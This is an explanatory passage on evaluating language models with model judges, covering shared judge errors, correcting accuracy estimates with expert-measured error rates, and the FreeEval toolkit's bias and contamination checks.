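Adding more judges doesn't help when they all lack the same knowledge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that four judges all gave the wrong mark in 17% to 32% of cases on most of the graded scales they tested, and in 64% of cases on one set of student essays. In the study of mathematical proofs, a majority vote of three judges also did worse than the best of the three alone.

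Experts can provide the missing information by marking a sample of the same replies. This shows how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and an evaluator can use those rates to correct the results for the rest. If *t* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and *q* the share of all answers that it accepts, then the estimated share of right answers is

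(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers checked a judge model's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge agreed with them in 88.3% of cases. It was strict, accepting 85% of the answers they considered right and only 3% of those they considered wrong. If it accepted 50% of another model's answers, correcting for these error rates would put the true share of right answers at about 57%.

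This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with the new model. If a candidate's errors are more convincing, the judge might accept 20% of its wrong answers. The same 50% would then mean that only about 46% of its answers were right. The experts should therefore mark some replies from every candidate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. It still needs enough expert marks to estimate those rates. If a judge accepts 10 of 100 wrong replies in a sample, the true rate at which it accepts wrong replies could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%.

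For KIEval, experts could mark 100 of a candidate's 1,000 replies on one dataset and compare their average mark with the judge's. They would need to read the whole conversation up to each reply and include replies from late rounds, where errors have had time to build up.

### FreeEval

FreeEval, a toolkit that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes several of these checks. It has an interface where people can score answers or choose between two, and it comes with existing human verdicts from sources such as MT-Bench and LLMBar. Other modules test a judge for position and length bias, or use average loss and Min-K% Prob to check for contamination.

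A user lists the steps in a configuration file, such as a run of ARC-Challenge followed by a contamination check. The file records the settings, so a second team can repeat the run or have experts mark the saved replies.

The tools have the same limits as the methods they contain. Min-K% Prob missed the fine-tuning leak in the KIEval experiment, and a bias test can't show whether a verdict is factually right. Yu and colleagues' published experiments measure FreeEval's speed and the effect of different prompt formats, but not how well its checks catch a bad judge. An evaluator still has to find people who know the subject and have them mark replies.
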